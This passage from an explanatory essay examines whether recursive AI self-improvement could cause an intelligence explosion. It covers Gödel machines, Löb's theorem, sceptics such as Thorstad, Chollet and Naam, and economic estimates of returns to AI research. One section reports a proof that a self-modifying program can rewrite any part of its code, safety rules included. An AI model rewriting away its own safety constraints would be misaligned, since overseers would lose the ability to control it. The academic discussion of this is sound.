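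To make proofs easier to find, the initial searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs instead of listing proofs directly, since a short program can produce a very long proof. The search time then depends mainly on the length of the generating program. If the programming language has 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions is one of about 10^34 possibilities, and a program of 100 instructions is one of about 10^170. At 10^18 steps a second, 10^34 steps would take about 300 million years. The method is far faster than listing proofs, but it is practical only if the right program is very short or the designer has built in good guidance about where to search.

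In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical Gödel machine existed yet and that building one would probably require carefully choosing the axioms and initial proof searcher. The Gödel machine paper ends with a similar question about which useful theorems a designer should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. The theory leaves that choice to the designer, but in practice the choice might determine whether the machine ever improves.

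### Why a machine cannot fully trust its own proofs

Even with unlimited computing power, a machine that relies on proof would face a logical limit. Suppose it reasons in a formal system S and is considering whether to build a successor that also reasons in S and takes an action whenever it can prove in S that the action is good. The successor is supposed to be more intelligent, so the original machine can't work out all of the successor's actions in advance. It would need a general reason to approve the successor, such as that anything provable in S is true.

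The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent formal system S cannot prove, for every statement P, that "if S proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this about P only if it can also prove P itself. If S could prove it for every P, S could prove everything, including that 0 = 1. Before approving any action by its successor, the machine would therefore have to be able to prove for itself that the action was good, and it would then gain little from the successor's greater intelligence.

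HSEARCH has the same kind of limit. The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that nobody can prove HSEARCH correct within the proof system it searches, because such a proof would also prove the system consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. HSEARCH runs other programs only if it can prove them correct, so it would never choose a copy of itself.

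It is less clear how much this affects a Gödel machine, which compares two futures, one where it makes a rewrite now and one where it doesn't. In both, it may go on rewriting itself based on its proofs. If a rewrite only makes the proof searcher faster, any doubt about the axioms applies to both futures, and the machine may be able to show that one is better without resolving the doubt. A rewrite that lets the successor act on proofs in new ways is harder to justify, because the machine must show that those actions will be good. In his answer about destructive rewrites, Schmidhuber explains what the machine must prove, but he doesn't show that it can prove it.

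Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. One way around the obstacle is to rely on a stronger formal system's ability to prove that a weaker one is sound. A machine that reasons in a system S₁₀ could approve a successor that reasons in the weaker S₉, which could approve one in S₈, and so on. But each machine would have a weaker logic than its maker, and the one that reasons in S₀ could not approve any successor.

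Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that avoid this decline, but acknowledged that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to make. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the wider problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), which they named after Vinge. An agent cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because it would then already be as intelligent as the successor. It therefore needs more abstract reasons to trust the successor. Fallenstein and Soares used proof-based agents as the best formal model available, though they thought it unlikely that real systems would rely entirely on proof. Zhang and colleagues mention another partial remedy, in which a system gives up certainty and reasons about its own beliefs in terms of probability.

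These results limit what a machine can guarantee about its successors, but machines can improve without guarantees. People have never proved that their own reasoning is sound, but they still build better computers. Similarly, an AI company can use one model to help build the next without proving that the next is trustworthy. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, though doing it may be unwise.

### Self-reference as a threshold

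Zhang and colleagues have tried to extend the theory by identifying what a system needs before it can keep improving itself. They start from von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. He observed that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine had a part that built things from instructions, a part that copied the instructions, a controller, and a tape that described the entire machine.

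Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to decide what to change. To show that such programs are possible, they use a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like the one the procedure turns it into. If the procedure simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and writes a modified version, the theorem yields a program that does all this to its own code.

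They prove that such a program can reach any other program through a series of self-modifications, so no part of its code, including a safety rule, is permanently protected from change. These changes need not be improvements, because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every modification and works through the possible programs one after another. This process would eventually reach a superintelligent program, if one exists, but only because it eventually reaches every program.

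They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Schmidhuber had already considered this kind of objection. He replied that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it cannot prove, and that a problem with no general solution may still be solvable in the cases that matter. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine when they replace its evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite exactly when a Gödel machine would. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore applies to this version, which also has the same problem of finding the proofs.

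Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models have probably not crossed the threshold, partly because a model has no established access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and there are far too many of them to fit in the text it can process at once. But their proof that a system needs a full internal description of itself assumes that nobody supplies one from outside. AI companies store their models' code and weights and could let a model work on them. Zhang and colleagues regard such a system as still dependent on outside support, which is reasonable if the question is whether one program can improve entirely on its own, but is not a reason to think that recursive self-improvement in a laboratory would stall.

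### Whether better theorem provers would be enough

In 2006, Schmidhuber addressed a common question about the Gödel machine, which was whether automated theorem proving was very hard, given that AI systems couldn't prove anything significant without human help. He answered that important proofs increasingly relied on computers, and that humans and Gödel machines faced the same basic limits. Events have supported him on this point. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often with proofs that a computer could check. These systems do not go through all possible proofs in order of length, so the figure of 10^301 steps can't be used to estimate what they can find. Schmidhuber's design allows any initial proof searcher, so a Gödel machine built today could start with one of these systems.

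A powerful prover would help only with rewrites whose usefulness can be proved, such as a faster way to carry out an exact calculation. But the usefulness of a new method for training a language model depends on the training data, the tasks people will give the model, and how well its skills carry over from one task to another. A proof that the method produces a better model would therefore need axioms about the world as well as mathematical ones.

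Schmidhuber thought that probability theory would handle this. The axioms can describe a range of possible environments, and the machine can prove statements about expected reward across them. It can also learn from experience, because one of its instructions turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem. A Gödel machine could therefore test a new training method on a small scale, record the result and use it as a step in a proof that the method is worth adopting.

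But the proof guarantees an improvement only if its assumptions are true. If the axioms allow every environment that a computer could simulate, they probably cover the real one, but calculating an expected reward across all those environments is infeasible. Narrower assumptions make the calculation easier but may be false, in which case the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. A stronger theorem prover does not help the designer choose the right assumptions. Hutter acknowledged a similar limit when he wrote that his theorem did not help with poorly specified problems.

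Schmidhuber argued that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, then "humans cannot do much either". The history of machine learning suggests otherwise. Researchers have adopted most of its methods because they worked in trials, usually without proof that they would keep working. Later self-modifying programs inspired by the Gödel machine also relied on testing instead of proof.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, raised a broader doubt in a comment published with Schmidhuber's 2012 essay. He said he had not tried to follow all the mathematics. He mainly objected to how Schmidhuber formulated the problem, as a robot that lives through a series of discrete time steps, whereas animals deal with many kinds of sensory information and control many moving parts at once. He saw no reason to believe that the work would close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or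 human toddlers. He was also unimpressed by the neural networks described in the essay, which were winning handwriting recognition competitions. He wanted to see machines match the mathematical, scientific or linguistic achievements of outstanding students, or build a model crane from a picture.

AI systems have since matched such students in mathematics and language. These systems are neural networks, and they descend from the work that Schmidhuber presented in 2006 as practical but neither optimal nor universal. So he was right that machines would make rapid progress, and Sloman underestimated what neural networks could do. But the progress did not come from HSEARCH or the Gödel machine, so it is little evidence that they are the blueprint.

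### An optimality theorem without a growth rate

Schmidhuber's theory supplies much of what Good left out. A Gödel machine can change almost any of its software, and it accepts a change when it has proved the target theorem, which states that making the change is better than waiting. But the theory doesn't explain how each gain affects the size and speed of the next. The theorem doesn't specify how much better the change is, how long the machine will need to find another, or whether the first makes the second easier to find.

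The theorem would hold both for a Gödel machine that doubled its speed every year for a century and for one that made a single gain of 1% and never found another proof. An optimal rewrite can even make the machine less intelligent. Schmidhuber gave the example of an environment in which the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, which would end its self-improvement.

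Schmidhuber used a different kind of argument to estimate the date of a singularity, based on the shrinking intervals between breakthroughs. In his 2006 essay, he noted that about two centuries separated the first mechanical calculator, in 1623, from Charles Babbage's idea of a programmable computer. Another century passed before the first working programmable computers and the theory behind them, and then half a century before the World Wide Web in 1990. If each interval is half as long as the one before, the next breakthrough was due in about 2015 and the series converges around 2040. He found the same pattern in 40,000 years of human history, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer.

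He also warned readers not to take this too seriously. He wrote that because he was born in 1963, he might be inclined to find patterns that put the event within his lifetime. A historian in 1525 could have used the same method on the printing press, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber suspected that such patterns might come from the way people remember the past, giving more memory to recent events than to distant ones. The forecast does not use the Gödel machine, whose theorems contain no rate of improvement from which to calculate a date. Calculating one would require knowing how much each advance speeds up the next, which economists try to estimate with growth equations.

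## The sceptics' view that the claims outrun the evidence

Neither Chalmers's premises nor Schmidhuber's theorems specify how fast machines would improve. Sceptics regard this as a serious gap, because an intelligence explosion is fast by definition. Many earlier critics instead doubted that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines would soon reach the human level. Thorstad granted both claims for the sake of argument and questioned only the assumptions about growth, so AI progress since he wrote does not by itself refute his objection.

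Thorstad's wording has softened a little. In the 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024, he calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends "low" credence. He still writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he now adds that others may disagree.

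### How much growth the hypothesis requires

Thorstad states the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, and that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period. The hypothesis also holds that the growth will continue until it causes a discontinuity in human history, with people's fate depending on agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than they are.

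Even exponential growth can be too slow to produce a singularity. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most writers therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad reports a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

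Many things grow very fast for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population levels off at about 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who expects fast growth in AI to continue over several orders of magnitude therefore needs a reason beyond the growth observed so far.

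Readers of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses the working paper, questioned the word "sustained". One saw no reason why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. The response was that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The reader replied that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world, however long the growth continues afterwards. The disagreement was more about what counts as a singularity than about how AI will develop.

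Chalmers's argument requires less growth than Thorstad's hypothesis. If each generation is more intelligent than the last by the same δ, and the generations are short enough, machines reach superintelligence within decades without any acceleration. So evidence against sustained hyperbolic growth does not count against every singularity in Chalmers's sense. Evidence that the gains shrink, as McDermott expected, would be more damaging to Chalmers's argument.

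### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, meaning that it is unlikely before anyone considers the specific evidence. He argues that defenders must give "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, not just show that it is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it. Until they do, he thinks low credence is appropriate.

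The amount of evidence this requires depends on the prior. If the prior is one in ten, reaching even odds takes evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the prior is one in a thousand, the evidence has to be 999 times as likely. Thorstad doesn't give a prior, so two readers could agree with him about every piece of evidence and still assign the hypothesis very different probabilities.

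One could try to estimate the number from how often anything has grown in this way, but the estimate depends on what is compared. A commenter on *Summary* pointed to 2020 work by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, the commenter argued, it isn't extraordinary to expect the pattern to continue, or machine intelligence to rise a great deal along with it. But the population forecast for 2026 also came from extending a hyperbolic trend.

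The sceptical case may also count the same reasons twice. Sustained growth may seem improbable at the outset because ideas usually get harder to find and bottlenecks usually appear, but Thorstad lists these as separate reasons for doubt. Anyone who has already used them to set a low prior can't use them again to lower it further.

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Someone who starts at one in a thousand would reach about 1% after seeing evidence only ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Thorstad's standard is reasonable for believing in an intelligence explosion, but too strict for deciding whether to study it.

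### Why improvement might slow down

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

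Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour. Productivity fell even though the field already had some of the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs, since engineers design chips on computers that earlier chips made faster. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from the people working on it.

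That is probably right, but falling productivity need not slow progress. Transistor counts kept doubling because research effort rose along with the difficulty. If AI systems did the research, each improvement could increase the effort available for the next, and progress would speed up whenever effort grew faster than difficulty. A commenter on *Summary* made this point against a blog post in which Thorstad concluded that the pace would steadily slow if each doubling of intelligence were harder than the last. The commenter noted that the paper avoids this mistake. There, Thorstad claims only that diminishing returns would put "substantial downward pressure" on growth.

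Bottlenecks are another reason to expect slower growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. Thorstad, who takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, thinks it unlikely that mining, factory construction and energy supply could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits add to the problem. The transistors in the best chips he describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them.

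These limits are real, but a tenfold increase in the speed of research would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The calculation also assumes that the steps of the process stay the same, but researchers sometimes find a way to skip the slow one. Chalmers accepted from the start that physics would eventually stop the growth. Thorstad's examples make it likely that hardware would delay an explosion, but they don't show that growth would stop near human level.

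His last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, but Thorstad thinks few people would accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

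Part of this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related objection by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that growth which looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another. Walsh used this objection against the singularity, but it weakens Thorstad's evidence just as much.

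Thorstad invited defenders to supply a better measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR has since produced a candidate, which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. That time has risen exponentially, but a system that can do tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as intelligent.

### The arguments for rapid growth

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that small differences between designers had large effects then but deny that this will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

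Bostrom gave a more detailed argument, based on a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. In this version of the model, a system works on improving itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic. The explosion therefore depends on improvement becoming easier as the system becomes more intelligent.

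Bostrom supported that assumption by asking readers to suppose that, under roughly constant effort, a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that a doubling of transistors is not a doubling of intelligence, and that historically the effort rose enormously, which suggests that recalcitrance increased.

Bostrom also described ways improvement might be easy at first. Programmers could simplify an emulated brain to make it run faster, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason they would lead all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom further suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly improve once its general reasoning was good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks these two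 suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

This is a strong reply to Bostrom's historical argument, but it doesn't rule out other routes to hyperbolic growth. Better AI may also be cheaper to run, so a laboratory could run more AI researchers as well as more capable ones. Effort would then grow faster than intelligence, and growth could be hyperbolic even if recalcitrance stayed constant. Thorstad does not claim to exclude such cases. He writes that his reasons do not make the hypothesis physically impossible, but place the burden of argument on its defenders.

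### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different case in the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He denied that intelligence is a property of a brain or program alone. He argued that a human brain works because it has a human body, a human environment and a culture to learn from, and asked how well it would do in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. On his view, most human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a program that improved only its own reasoning would soon be limited by its surroundings.

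Some of Chalmers's commentators had made similar points about bodies and culture. Chalmers answered that designers could give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. AI systems also inherit much of human culture through the text they train on. Chollet's argument gives good reason to doubt that an isolated program could become superintelligent by rewriting itself, but much less reason to doubt that a laboratory or an industry full of AI researchers could speed up its own progress.

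Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since it produces instruments and computers that help with further science. He noted that the number of researchers had doubled every 15 to 20 years, yet he judged that physics made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He put this down to easy discoveries running out, the difficulty of coordinating larger fields, and the longer training that new researchers need.

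Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so the claim that it has been linear rests largely on judgement. Chollet also wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but the recent proofs by AI systems have made that example out of date. A workforce that doubles every 15 to 20 years grows by only about 4% or 5% a year. If companies could double the number of AI systems doing research every few months, effort would grow far faster than in the period Chollet described. These systems might also need less of the training and coordination that slow human science, though they would still run out of easy discoveries.

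### Whether anyone can see an explosion in 2026

More recent sceptics accept that AI now contributes to AI research but question whether it contributes enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated from the data then available that the feedback from AI to AI research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology ever has, but he doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would cause a sudden explosion.

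A simplified calculation illustrates his estimate. Suppose a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of the same size. In a loop five times too weak, each gain would lead to another only a fifth as large, so an improvement of 10 points would lead to another 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If the loop were ten times too weak, the total would be about 11.1. AI would help improve AI, but the feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the gains people made by other means.

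Naam compared measured progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecast very rapid automation of AI research, and with forecasts of the length of tasks AI agents could complete. He argued that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, that impressive figures for AI's contribution hide sharply diminishing returns, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace. He also used OpenAI's data as evidence that the self-improvement loop was weak.

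He also suggested that developers may need better AI just to maintain their pace. If the remaining problems get harder as fast as AI gets more helpful, AI could do most of the work at a laboratory without speeding up progress. This would explain how a company can report that AI writes most of its code while outsiders see no explosion.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled is evidence against that, but it is weaker evidence against his main claim, because a loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. A more serious problem for his claim is that the loop's strength may change. People still direct much of the work, and their time limits how much AI can speed it up. If AI took over directing the work too, an estimate from 2026 could be far too low. Naam acknowledged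 that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he might be the next to do so, and that the subject needed better data.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, said he was agnostic and doubted that the question matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. The question matters more to anyone who has to prepare, because progress spread over fourteen years leaves much more time to react than the same progress in a few months.

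### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio asked in November 2026 what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A system that improves itself needs some signal of what counts as better, and in an automated loop that signal replaces human judgement. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer, and developers train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results. Salvaggio credits this method with many of the recent gains, but he argues that gains on tasks with checkable answers don't show that a model is getting better at the rest of research, such as choosing what to investigate. He compares a closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise.

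Salvaggio's evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate their own experiments, and the papers' human authors then graded the results. He says the agents could set up the engineering but failed badly at almost everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that were obviously not working.

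The experiment is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team. But if the "self" in "self-improvement" is a whole laboratory, people can supply the judgement that models lack while the models speed up the rest. Progress would then depend on how much of the work still has to be done by people, which makes Salvaggio's objection a version of the bottleneck argument. The objection would be weaker if later models became better at judging research.

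Salvaggio also drew attention to who benefits from talk of an intelligence explosion. His article appeared the day before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public for the first time, when it hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also redacted the evidence that METR found most useful in assessing the company's progress, saying it might help competitors.

None of this makes the company's claims false. Good and Chalmers made the basic argument long before there were shares in AI laboratories to sell. But a commercial interest makes an unsupported statement weaker evidence, because a company that would profit from a claim might make it whether or not it was true. Outsiders should give more weight to measurements they can check, which the redactions make harder, and they can also look at what companies do. A post that Smith quoted in his introduction to Naam's essay reports that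 OpenAI's Noam Brown ranked recursive self-improvement well above making models that sell. If that is accurate, the company is putting resources behind the idea, which suggests that it believes the claim, though it could still be mistaken.

### Unlikely, or too vague to judge

Thorstad, Chollet and Naam think the claim of an intelligence explosion is clear enough to assess and probably false. Other sceptics doubt that it is clear enough to have a probability at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised one such worry in his commentary on Chalmers, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). According to Chalmers, Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

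Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might work with a measure that people had not devised. The first reply leaves open the problem raised by Hutter's chess example, which is how to compare machines far above the human level with one another.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) extends the worry to the idea of a singularity itself. People disagree about whether it is an event or a period and whether there has been more than one, which casts doubt on whether the idea is coherent. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) proposes to remove the ambiguity by defining a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Intelligence would then pass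 every level, so nobody would need to agree on which one counts. But this definition is too demanding to be useful, because it excludes a process that levelled off at a million times the human level.

Someone who thinks the claim has no definite meaning can't consistently call it improbable as well. But a sceptic can argue that every precise version is either unlikely or less important than it sounds. Thorstad comes close to this argument when he discusses the 33-million-fold rise in transistors. He asks defenders for a sense of "intelligence" in which computers have improved that much, and in which that improvement would also bring the powers they attribute to superintelligence.

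Dennett later accepted that the idea made sense but predicted that it would come to nothing. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he granted it "a certain scientific plausibility" but thought it distracted people from the danger of giving too much authority to machines that understand very little. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a public conversation with Chalmers moderated by Brockman (2019), Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He wanted intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. Chalmers answered that companies and armies would have strong incentives to let AI act without people, and AI companies' efforts to automate their own research have so far supported his view.

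Some philosophers have responded to the sceptics by defending a more modest claim. In a paper with Tom Davidson, the Rutgers philosopher Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued that there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer good ones against it, than many philosophers assume. They distinguished a strong version from a weak one, which they considered much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to affect safety. Researchers can test this kind of claim by measuring how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI, without comparing machines with people and mice.

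## The economists' view that the question turns on measurable returns to research

Economists who study growth have long asked how research effort improves technology, and how much harder each advance makes the next. If AI systems do the research, better technology also means more researchers, so the economists' equations describe a feedback loop. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a few numbers. Recalcitrance has a similar role in Bostrom's equation, but economists have a way to estimate their version from data.

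### The growth model

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

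(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers, as it did in the chip industry. Jones suggested that better technology helped supply them by allowing the population to grow.

AI could supply them much more directly. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power provides. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power, C, then has

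L = C · A

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β)

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β)

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β), where k = δ · C^λ

The returns exponent, p, is therefore 1 + λ − β, and the growth rate is k · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and the growth rate rises without limit. If β is greater, the growth rate falls. Ord (2026) sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution in much earlier models.

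Small differences in β greatly affect how A grows. If λ is 0.6, p is 1.1 when β is 0.5 and 0.9 when β is 0.7. The table shows A's growth in both cases, and in the exponential case between them, if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

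With p at 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to ten years, much as the shrinking generations in Chalmers's example added up to four. With p at 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, but A still rises a thousandfold in ten years. Progress can therefore be very fast even with a returns exponent below 1.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Exponential models often describe the start of a process that later levels off, and he thinks a model that goes to infinity could be used the same way. It would succeed if it fitted a large part of the rise before some limit took over.

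### Estimating the returns

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but to know whether growth accelerates, economists only need to know whether the ratio λ/β is above 1. They can get that ratio from historical growth rates. The growth rate in Jones's equation, δ · L^λ / A^β, stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate g_L and efficiency at rate g_A, that means

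λ · g_L = β · g_A, so λ/β = g_A / g_L

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, it is about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, call this ratio r, but Ord uses r for the returns exponent, p. Both have a threshold of 1, but their other values are not interchangeable. A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.1 if λ is 0.6, and to an exponent of 1.05 if λ is 0.3. In the example above, the lower exponent would move the vertical asymptote from ten years to twenty. An estimate of the ratio is therefore evidence about whether growth would accelerate, but not about how soon it would become explosive.

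Several groups have estimated the ratio from the history of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill covered both vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a new one.

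| Estimate of λ/β | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

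Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies wholly above 1. Language models are more relevant than chess programs because they now help with AI research, but Tadepalli's estimate also concerns language models and is close to the threshold. The estimates differ partly because most of the studies track how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given quality, while Tadepalli relies mainly on how much it takes to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have.

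The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort tripled every year, the ratio would be about 0.4 using the lowest estimate and about 2.1 using the highest.

Research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures it by the size of laboratories' staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. But researchers also had rapidly growing numbers of chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the discoveries depended on those chips, total effort grew faster than headcount, and the returns were lower than they appear.

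### When people still do part of the work

The core model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues dropped that assumption and derived a condition with three factors:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

The first factor is the ratio λ/β. The product of the other two is the percentage increase in research effort that comes from a 1% gain in software efficiency. In the core model this product is 1, so the condition is again that λ/β exceeds 1. While people still do much of the work, the product would normally be less than 1.

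Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses benchmark scores to place models on a common scale. They set the return to research at 1 because they assumed that efficiency and effort had both been tripling every year. Judging by past models, the third factor is about 6.5, which means that each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

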